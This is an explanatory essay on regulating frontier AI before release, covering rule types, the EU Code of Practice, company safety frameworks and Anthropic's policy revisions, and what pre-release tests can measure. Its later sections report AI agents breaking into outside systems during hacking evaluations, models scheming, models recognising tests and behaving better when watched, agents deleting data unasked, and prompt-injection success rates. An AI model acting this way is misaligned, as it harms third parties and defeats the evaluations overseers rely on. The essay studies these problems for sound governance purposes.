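# Can AI safety be made operational, measurable and enforceable before release without a universal checklist?

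## Checklists, outcome rules and process rules

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of companies build them, and each company has to decide whether a model is safe enough before releasing it to customers or the public. A government can leave that decision to the company or write rules for it. Those rules can specify the steps every developer must complete (a checklist), the result developers must achieve (an outcome rule), or how a company must find and handle its own risks (a process rule). Much of the debate over AI safety law is about which kind of rule to use for which parts of the problem.

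In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a model that writes software better than its predecessor. A few weeks before release, its testers notice that the model can sometimes find previously unknown security holes and write code that exploits them. The sales team has already promised customers a release date.

Under a checklist, the company runs the listed tests, files the results and releases the model. The list may omit a new ability that its writers did not anticipate because earlier models lacked it. The company can then complete every item even if its testers have found the ability and reported it only in their chat channel. If the list does cover the ability, the company cannot avoid the test by arguing that it is unnecessary.

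An outcome rule might require that the model give attackers no substantial help in breaking into computer systems. The company can choose how to meet the rule, such as by training the model to refuse, filtering requests, or selling only to vetted customers. The assessor has the hard job of determining, before anything goes wrong, whether the company has met the rule.

A process rule requires the company to have a procedure for looking for abilities like this one, a written plan for what happens when it finds one, and records showing that it followed the plan. Developers already publish such plans, which they call safety frameworks. But the rule leaves the company to decide, at least initially, how much hacking ability is too much.

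### Planning, acting and results

The theory behind process rules owes much to Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which divides a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, where output includes the good and bad effects on everyone else. Technology-based rules, such as checklists, intervene at the acting stage by prescribing equipment or steps. Performance-based rules, or outcome rules, intervene at the output stage. Management-based rules, or process rules, intervene at the planning stage. In practice, the types mix. A list of compulsory tests prescribes actions, but if it sets a pass mark for each test, it also prescribes results.

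Their clearest example is food safety. American regulators require meat and fish processors to follow a scheme called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A plant must identify the hazards at each stage of production and find the points where it can control them. For each point, it sets a limit, states how often it will check, and says what it will do when a reading is outside the limit. The plant chooses the limits and the methods. Its plan needs no advance approval, but inspectors can read the plan and the records, and can later find the plant in breach if the plan is inadequate.

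Coglianese and Lazer argue that a government would hand over so much to firms because information is costly. A regulator who knew everything could write a perfect rule of any type, but real regulators have to consider how much it costs to measure the results they care about, or a close proxy, and how alike firms are, both to each other and over time. An outcome rule will work where results are cheap to measure. Where firms are alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can find a good method once and require every firm to use it. The case for process rules is strongest where neither condition holds, because firms then know things about their own operations that the government can't cheaply learn.

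Coglianese and Lazer argue only that process rules are better than the alternatives in particular cases. They say explicitly that the benefits remain hypothetical until a regulator can make firms plan seriously and act on their plans.

### Does frontier AI meet the two conditions?

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that regulation works by generalising over a fairly stable class of things, and that AI is too varied to be one. AI steers cars, ranks social media posts and sorts job applications, so its harms can include collisions, teenagers' exposure to self-harm content and biased shortlists. The paper cites an MIT repository of over 1,000 risks.

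That argument covers AI as a whole, and it is somewhat weaker for frontier models alone. The American workplace rule on chemical accidents, one of Coglianese and Lazer's cases, governed more than 25,000 facilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives eight examples of frontier models, from eight companies. All eight are foundation models, which developers train with very large amounts of data and computing power and which can serve many purposes. Judging by these examples, the industry looks rather uniform at the time of the report.

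Frontier AI meets the first condition, but more because its technology keeps changing than because its makers differ. Coglianese and Lazer count a sector as homogeneous only if its technology is also stable, and frontier AI's isn't. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from the assumption that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are still new. It also notes that abilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so even the developer may not know what a model can do until it tests the model. There is also variety within each product, since one model drafts letters, writes code and helps with research.

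Coglianese and Lazer observed that checking every plan in advance becomes impractical when a regulator has many sites to oversee and few staff. With only a dozen or so AI developers, a regulator could read every plan, provided it had people able to understand them.

The second condition, that results are hard to measure, holds more plainly for the severe risks, because the result that matters is the absence of a catastrophe. Chemical safety has the same problem, since accidents are rare and no laboratory test shows that a plant handles its chemicals safely. Proxies would be enough if they tracked the risk well. For AI, the obvious proxies are evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold, but Bommasani and colleagues describe the field as lacking a rigorous science of evaluation. The amount of computing used in training, which several laws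 use to decide which models they cover, is an even less direct proxy, because it is a proxy for capability, which Schuett and colleagues note is itself a proxy for risk.

Neither condition holds for some parts of the problem. Anyone can check how a chatbot replies to a request for self-harm instructions, and Coglianese and Crum accept that a regulation might require it to offer a crisis line. They would also put an AI-assisted car brake through the ordinary brake test. Coglianese and Lazer say a regulator can apply their analysis to each component of a problem separately and end up with a mixture of rule types.

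### The trouble with a universal list

Critics of a universal checklist tend to understate its advantages. Specific rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge. They are also harder to evade, because a developer that writes its own plan can leave out an awkward hazard that a universal checklist would require it to cover.

It is hard to decide what a universal checklist should contain, because models that look similar from outside can differ in ways that matter for safety. Coglianese and Crum describe how changes in training settings, or in how engineers prepare the data, can greatly change a model's behaviour, so a test that detects a danger in one model may miss it in another. A fixed checklist item can even hinder safety. Their example is a ban on using race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate from postal codes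 that correlate with race, and a blanket ban may stop the developer from discovering this.

Capabilities also change between versions, while a checklist covers the risks that worried people when they wrote it. Existing standards have arguably already become outdated in this way. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI-specific risk management standards predate frontier models and address narrow systems, which do one job. An agency can revise its list, but they find no stable scientific consensus to guide the revision. Bommasani and colleagues warn that policymakers may have to replace the metrics behind their thresholds as well as the numbers.

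Developers can also train to the test. They have to know what is on a checklist to follow it, and they can then train a model on the test questions or similar ones, either deliberately or because the material has leaked into the training data. The model's score improves, even though it may be just as dangerous as before. Keeping the questions secret helps, but then someone other than the developer has to write them, guard them and replace them as they leak.

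These are arguments against relying on a checklist alone, and they are compatible with using a short one. Schuett and colleagues describe a spectrum from specific rules to broad principles, where each requirement can have a different position that changes over time. They recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and shifting towards rules as knowledge grows. They state the assumptions behind this advice, including that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can tolerate the uncertainty. Someone who rejects these assumptions should want more rules sooner.

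A rule's type doesn't determine how specific it is. For example, "AI systems should be safe and secure" is a very vague outcome rule, while a process rule can specify which meeting must be held and who must sign off.

### Compliance on paper

The main objection to process rules is that a company can follow the process without reducing the risk. Coglianese and Lazer raise this objection to their own proposal, warning that firms may treat planning as mere paperwork.

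They model the incentives as a two-stage decision. A firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost C, and then whether to carry out the plan, for a payoff M that it learns only after planning. Without regulation, the firm plans if the expected payoff E(M) is larger than C, and acts if M turns out to be positive. If it sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to it, E(M) is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Suppose the regulator then forces firms to act on what they find, and there is also a 10% chance of finding a problem that would cost the firm $2 million to fix, with only the public benefiting from the fix. E(M) drops to minus $100,000, so the firm does better by not planning.

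Penalties can partly fix this. In the example, the expected penalty for not planning has to exceed $100,000 plus the cost of planning. If the regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine must exceed ten times that amount. A second penalty has to cover firms that plan but don't act, and Coglianese and Lazer think that needing both penalties is probably the most common case. But a penalty for having no plan only ensures that the firm writes one, and if the regulator can't judge the plan's quality, the firm will write the cheapest one it can.

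The same incentive exists in AI. A developer that must delay a release whenever an evaluation shows a dangerous ability has a reason to test less rigorously. Insiders' expertise is what justifies a process rule, but it also makes the rule easy to abuse, because insiders can most easily keep quiet about the hazards that only they would spot. The other types of rule fail when nobody can measure the result or prescribe the method, and in those conditions it's also hard to say what good management looks like. Coglianese and Crum reply that a process rule needs continuing oversight from people inside and outside the company, with audits and access to the records. That seems right, but it makes the whole scheme depend on the quality of the oversight.

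### Operational, measurable, enforceable

Whether a process rule can do better than paper turns on three properties.

A requirement is **operational** if the staff who must follow it can tell what to do next. Two of the rules that Coglianese and Lazer compare differ widely in this respect. Massachusetts required firms that use toxic chemicals to make "a good faith and reasonable effort" to identify ways of using less. An engineer reading that knows the aim and little else. The federal Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents was specific enough for an engineer to start work immediately. It required written steps for initial start-up, normal running, emergency shutdown and several other named situations, with refresher training at least every three years.

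A rule is **measurable** if two competent assessors, given the same evidence, would reach similar findings. A duty to adopt "appropriate" procedures does poorly by this standard, because the firm and the inspector may interpret the word differently, and an inspector too close to the firm can interpret it generously. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two assessors can agree that a company ran a test even if the test is useless.

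It is **enforceable** if someone can prove a breach and the breach has a consequence. The Massachusetts law was meant to make firms plan and then act on their plans, but only the planning was enforceable. Firms had to write a plan and have a state-authorised planner certify it, and could then shelve it without breaking the law.

A checklist can easily be operational, measurable and enforceable and still miss the danger, as the imagined company's did. A process rule is more likely to catch the danger, but it is harder to write one that meets those three criteria. Adding detail helps, though Coglianese and Lazer warn that too much detail removes the flexibility that was the reason for choosing a process rule.

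By 2026 legislators had largely settled which type of rule to use, and the details had become urgent. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and eleven others, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how hypothetical risks became documented incidents, with models exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. The paper argues that a rule written too early may lock in something ineffective, while one written too late leaves people exposed. California now has to decide which companies the law should cover, how to sort incident reports, and how detailed a company's safety framework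 must be.

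## Turning a duty to be safe into specific commitments

A safety framework has to turn a duty to keep risk acceptable into steps that staff can follow. A complete framework states which risks the company looks for, what level of each risk triggers action, how staff test for that level, which safeguard it requires, who decides, how exceptions work, and what records the company keeps.

The main written example comes from the European Union, whose AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks (roughly, large-scale harms). The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. The European Commission points out that the chapter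 concerns only a small number of companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

### The parts of a safety framework

A company that has signed the Code begins by listing the risks its model could pose. It starts from the types of risk in an appendix and considers past incidents, similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. It must include four risks whatever its own analysis shows. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This short checklist within a process rule prevents a developer from leaving out the best-known hazards. For each risk, the company then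 writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, and decides how many to write and how detailed to make them.

The next part is the **threshold**. The framework must contain criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including a series of risk tiers, and the company must justify them. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must state its assumptions. Having made this estimate, the company has less excuse for being unprepared when such a model arrives. Each company still sets its own tiers, so two companies could choose quite different levels for cyber risk and each offer a justification.

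The company evaluates a model at two levels of effort. Throughout the model's life, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, based on measures such as elapsed time, training compute or the number of users with access. For example, it could run an automated set of hacking tasks each time training compute doubles. Worrying results can lead to a broader assessment or to the full process, which the company must complete before putting the model on the market even if the lighter tests raise no concerns. In the full process, it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. The analysis combines tests of the model with background research, a description of how the harm would unfold, an estimate of the risk and monitoring after release. The company can reuse earlier work that still applies.

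If the risks are not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and goes back to the first step. After adding a filter, for example, it has to assess the model again with the filter in place. The framework must also describe which safeguards would be needed at each tier, but only at a high level.

The framework must state who is responsible for assessing and reducing risk, and whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision to go ahead, and through what process. A company could apparently satisfy the second requirement by stating that outsiders have no influence.

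Every framework also needs a way to handle **exceptions**. The Code does this partly by requiring a company to review its framework within twelve months of putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is failing. The company must list each time it didn't follow the framework, explain why, and make a plan if this could happen again. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety framework of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires extra approval beforehand in some cases. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the company's risk assessments, but the board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks that competitors' models already pose.

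The last part is the **record**. Each new version of the framework must have a version number, a date, and a changelog explaining what changed and why. The company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must give the AI Office access to the unredacted framework, and to each update, within five business days of confirming it. It must also report to the AI Office on the measures and processes it has carried out, and on serious incidents. Samwald and colleagues want companies to start tracking relevant information before an incident occurs, because by the time a company notices one, the evidence may be scattered or overwritten.

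The chapter is operational on sequence and deadlines but less so on levels, and it qualifies the trigger points, the scenarios and the framework review with the word "appropriate". The main limit on the company's discretion is that its framework must be "state-of-the-art", so the standard should rise as other companies improve. But this helps only if some company has already worked out a good answer.

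METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a template with example language and placeholders, based mainly on the chapter. METR cautions that the template may not fully adhere to the Code. Such a template can save a developer much of the drafting, but the developer still has to choose its own thresholds and safeguards.

### Rewriting one promise

The company in the earlier hypothetical had testers who found that its new model could exploit unknown security holes. Suppose its policy was "we will release only if risk is acceptable". It could replace that sentence with the following clause, in which all the numbers are invented:

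> Before each release, the security team will give the model 40 tasks, each of which requires breaking into a program through an unpublished flaw. The team will use a version of the model without refusal training, give it the tools a skilled attacker would have, and allow $2,000 of computing per task. A model that succeeds at four or more tasks is classed as Tier 2. The company will not release a Tier 2 model to the public until it has filters that block requests for working attack code, and ten outside testers have each spent 50 hours trying and failing to get such code past them. The head of safety decides whether the company has met these conditions. Only the board can grant an exception, and it must do so in writing, with reasons, before the release. The company will keep the test results, the decision and any exception for ten years.

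This commitment settles questions that the original sentence left open. The company can't skip the test just because the model seems fine, or test only the version that refuses most requests. If the model succeeds at five tasks, nobody can argue that five is too few to matter. The head of safety can't release the model just because the sales team points to a promised release date. An inspector who reads the file later can tell whether the company kept its commitment, and a second inspector would probably agree.

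The clause doesn't explain why the threshold is four tasks. A model that succeeds at three has shown that it can break into software through unknown flaws, yet the clause lets the company release it without any filters. A team under pressure could choose 40 hard tasks to keep the model below the threshold. The tasks may not resemble real attacks, and the model may do worse if it recognises that it is being tested. The clause also ignores other dangers, such as a model that is very good at tricking people into revealing their passwords.

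The rewrite also replaces the company's promise that the risk would be acceptable with a promise to pass a test that stands in for it. To justify a threshold of four tasks, the company would have to state how much risk it accepts (for example, what probability of how much damage) and explain why a model that succeeds at three tasks stays within that limit. Few companies have tried to do this in public.

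### What companies have committed to

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve of them have done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. A company gets 0% on a criterion its framework doesn't mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

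Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by copying the best existing approach to each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
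| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The ceiling is more informative than the raw scores, which are unsurprisingly low for a young industry measured against a benchmark that Stelling and colleagues describe as aspirational. A company could score nearly three times the median using only commitments that its competitors have already made. Governance has the most room for this kind of copying. For example, seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit, which is well established in other industries. Risk analysis has the least room, and OpenAI's score there already matches the 28% ceiling, so it has almost nothing to gain from copying its peers.

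The rewritten clause didn't settle how much risk the company accepts, which is part of risk analysis. All twelve companies score below 25% on defining their **risk tolerances**. Their thresholds often depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition someone could check. The criteria don't require much precision. A company could express its tolerance as an amount of economic damage or a number of deaths, and a described scenario would be enough for one of the criteria.

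The companies do even worse on **unknown risks**, where every score is between 0% and 10%. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, could reveal new risks, and NVIDIA writes that it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve commits to a process for finding them. This is a serious gap, because the main argument for process rules over checklists was that developers would look for dangers nobody had listed. Judging by these documents, companies have mostly written short checklists of their own, and most monitor only two to four categories of risk.

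Companies may do more in practice than they have written down. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper, for example, but Stelling and colleagues gave credit only for commitments in the frameworks. Companies can also do less than they promised. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing the model and its test results), although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The scores also don't measure the quality of a commitment, so a company can score well for setting thresholds even if they are too high to catch anything.

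The ranking deserves less weight than the gaps that all the companies share. The scorers' judgement could easily account for differences of a few points, but it is less likely to explain why no company scores above 10% on a criterion. Meta comes out one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another assessment puts DeepMind far ahead. SaferAI, where the researchers work, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

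Companies also have a reason to keep their commitments vague. A detailed commitment is easier to break, and California's SB 53 allows fines when a developer breaks its own framework. A law that enforces whatever companies write will reward them for writing less, unless it also requires some minimum content.

### When the author can rewrite the rule

A company can also write a precise commitment and then change it when it becomes inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues describe a case that looks a lot like this. A draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

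The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023 as the first framework of this kind. It was based on "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards and would not train or deploy the model without them. The company described the early sets in detail and left the later ones mostly undefined. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the unconditional promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

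Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Longer studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish. Second, governments have moved slowly, and the political climate has turned against regulation. Third, a company may be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models by itself. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest security standard for protecting a model from theft is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

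These reasons rest on an argument in Anthropic's policy that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race against careless rivals, when a delay would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage and, by its own argument, do the least good.

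In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as public but not binding. These goals can still be specific. One was to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October 2026, after comparing the new system with bounties it had run between April and September. This goal is easier to check than many of the firm commitments in other companies' frameworks, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

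Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite, defends early commitments that a company expects to revise. He argues that a company that waits until it can write a perfect threshold may have nothing in place when the dangerous capability arrives. With a rough commitment, staff have to build the tests and safeguards, and they learn which parts they got wrong. Anthropic's history partly supports this. The company credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters against weapons-related requests. It also found that the original three-month testing schedule made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months.

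That argument works well for testing schedules, but less well for the promise to pause. People make such promises because they expect to be tempted later, and a promise that gives way to competitive pressure provides little protection against it. Earlier versions of the policy did reserve the right to change course if other developers didn't make similar commitments, so the rewrite wasn't a complete surprise. Karnofsky also goes beyond arguing for iteration. He now regards specific commitments as a mistaken strategy and prefers aspirational goals, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the rewrite by the blogger thezvi. But a company can revise its commitments often and still be bound by each version while it is in force.

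Thezvi gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, which will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. In a second post, thezvi describes the new policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

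If both points are right, the effect of the rewrite depends largely on what competitors do next.

One modest remedy is a changelog that gives reasons. Stelling and colleagues argue that without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its framework sensibly or weakened it. The EU Code already requires such a log. Anthropic also keeps one, but its entries vary in quality. The July 2026 entry has a long paragraph on why the company changed one threshold, while the entry for version 3.0, the largest change, is a single sentence and a link to a separate explanation.

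A changelog shows when a company has weakened a commitment but doesn't prevent it from doing so. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, and under the Code the AI Office may get an update up to five business days after the company confirms it. A stricter rule could require advance notice, or keep the old version in force for any model the company has already begun to test. Either would make it harder to move a threshold just as a model reaches it, while still letting the company revise its rules as it learns.

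### A threshold under strain

A clause can contain a number and still leave much unsettled, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation. In its example, if normal progress multiplies a measure of effective scale by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by about 81, which is two years' growth in one. Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to put into practice, and revised it in April and July 2026. In July it specified that the threshold isn't met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

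In November, METR's external *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive access to non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days later Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before the filing stated that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though with some uncertainty.

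Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But the difference could affect whether Anthropic must get an external review. The July version of the policy requires one when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. It's unclear whether a finding about future models would trigger that requirement.

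Anthropic was also considering changing the policy to preserve human control over its models' development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Revisions can therefore tighten a policy as well as loosen it.

At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), presents these steps as voluntary. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic had dropped its promise to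 pause nine months earlier, and it set the terms of this pause and can change them. Amodei also called for a law that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match, and a company couldn't remove those thresholds by revising its own policy.

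## What can be measured before a release

A threshold is useful only if someone can find out whether a model has reached it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treats a safety framework as an instrument that estimates something nobody can observe directly (the risk of a catastrophe) from things people can observe, such as test scores and red-teaming results. Kasirzadeh judges the instrument by two standards from the social sciences. **Validity** is how accurately a measure reflects what it should measure, and **reliability** is how consistent it is across evaluators and contexts. Two laboratories that give a model the same multiple-choice virology quiz will probably get similar scores, so the quiz is reliable. The quiz is valid only if those scores also reflect the model's ability to help someone grow a dangerous virus,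 which is much harder to find out.

### Abilities, tendencies, safeguards and process

Developers can measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how well they carry out their own processes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, released with the company's most capable model in September 2026, gives examples of each and is fairly open about their limits.

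A **capability** metric measures what a model can do when testers try hard to make it succeed. On 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, Astra picked exactly the right set of answers 55.78% of the time, while a virologist at the 80th percentile of experts would score about 31%. Success is good evidence that a model has an ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better prompt, better tools or more computing power might have led to success. OpenAI therefore calls its capability results a lower bound.

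Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 questions about the practical know-how involved in making a biological weapon, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. It lost most of the missing marks on questions it declined to answer fully. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the cautious choice, but another company could have reported the lower one and stayed below the same warning level.

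A **propensity** metric measures how often a model does something when it has a choice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI then built a test with extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting shortcut outside the assigned target. At maximum reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But these rates depend heavily on the setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Because the rate changed so much with the instructions, neither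 figure is much of a guide to what the model would do in an untested setting.

A **safeguard** metric records how often attackers get past the protections, which depends heavily on how many attempts they make. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. OpenAI measured Astra's resistance to these attacks at 99.79% per query. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 attacks with safeguards on and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but repetition alone makes a large difference. An attack that works once in 200 tries has about a 7% chance of working at least once in 15 independent attempts. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search shows only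 that those testers didn't find one in the time they had.

A **process** metric records whether the company did what it planned. Examples are the share of planned tests it completed and the time it took to fix a serious finding. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra but got four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

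Process metrics are probably the most reliable of the four, since days are easy to count. They also have the weakest connection to danger. A target for fixing serious findings quickly also gives staff a reason to classify findings as minor. Process metrics are most useful for interpreting the other results. For example, finding nothing alarming in four days of testing should be less reassuring than finding nothing in twenty.

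### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose testers run n independent trials and the model fails in none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because with any higher rate a clean run would be even less likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

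p ≈ 3/n

For example, 10,000 clean trials give an upper bound of 0.0003 on the failure rate. If the released model handles 10 million comparable requests a day, a perfect test record is compatible with up to 3,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't establish that. Lowering the bound to three failures a day would take 10 million clean trials.

If the model recognises a share a of the tests and always behaves well in those, however it behaves elsewhere, only the other (1 − a)n trials provide information about ordinary use, and the bound weakens to 3/((1 − a)n). At a = 0.9, only 1,000 of the 10,000 clean trials count, so the bound rises tenfold to 0.003, which allows up to 30,000 failures a day. Imperfect grading also weakens the bound, which doubles if the grader detects only half of the failures.

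Several assumptions behind these numbers don't hold in real use. Trials are often not independent samples of the situations a model will face, because testers run one scenario many times. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put Astra through a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. Those runs put a tight bound on the failure rate in that scenario but are weak evidence about other scenarios. Requests after release may also differ from the tests, since users do things that testers didn't think of and attackers deliberately search for failures. The formula also treats all failures as equally bad and assumes that the company releases the tested version with the same safeguards.

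Most of these problems make the bound too optimistic, but some tests make it too pessimistic. OpenAI builds many of its evaluations from cases that earlier models handled badly, so failure rates in those evaluations are higher than in ordinary traffic.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use by replaying its employees' past coding sessions. For each of 54,218 tasks, it kept the conversation up to the last turn and had Astra produce a new ending, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 endings (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol received 73 flags. At 10 million comparable tasks a day, Astra's rate would mean about 6,300 flags. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the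 3/n rule, that result is still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.0055%, or 550 in 10 million tasks.

This is better evidence about everyday coding than any test with a planted shortcut, although it covers only OpenAI's staff. OpenAI uses it mainly to compare models and warns against treating it as a direct measure of safety after release.

### Models that recognise tests

The share a in the formula stands for a real problem, **evaluation awareness**. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported on training meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly pursuing hidden aims. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about their situation and fell when they introduced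 reasoning about being evaluated. So awareness was affecting the measured behaviour, and some of the apparent improvement may have come from models noticing the tests.

Models have become fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors.

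Measuring awareness has its own validity problems. Li and colleagues found that the models' answers depended partly on which AI system had written the transcript, and that questions chosen to suit one model could understate another's score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of the twelve models. Because they asked the models directly, they measured whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it thinks about this unprompted.

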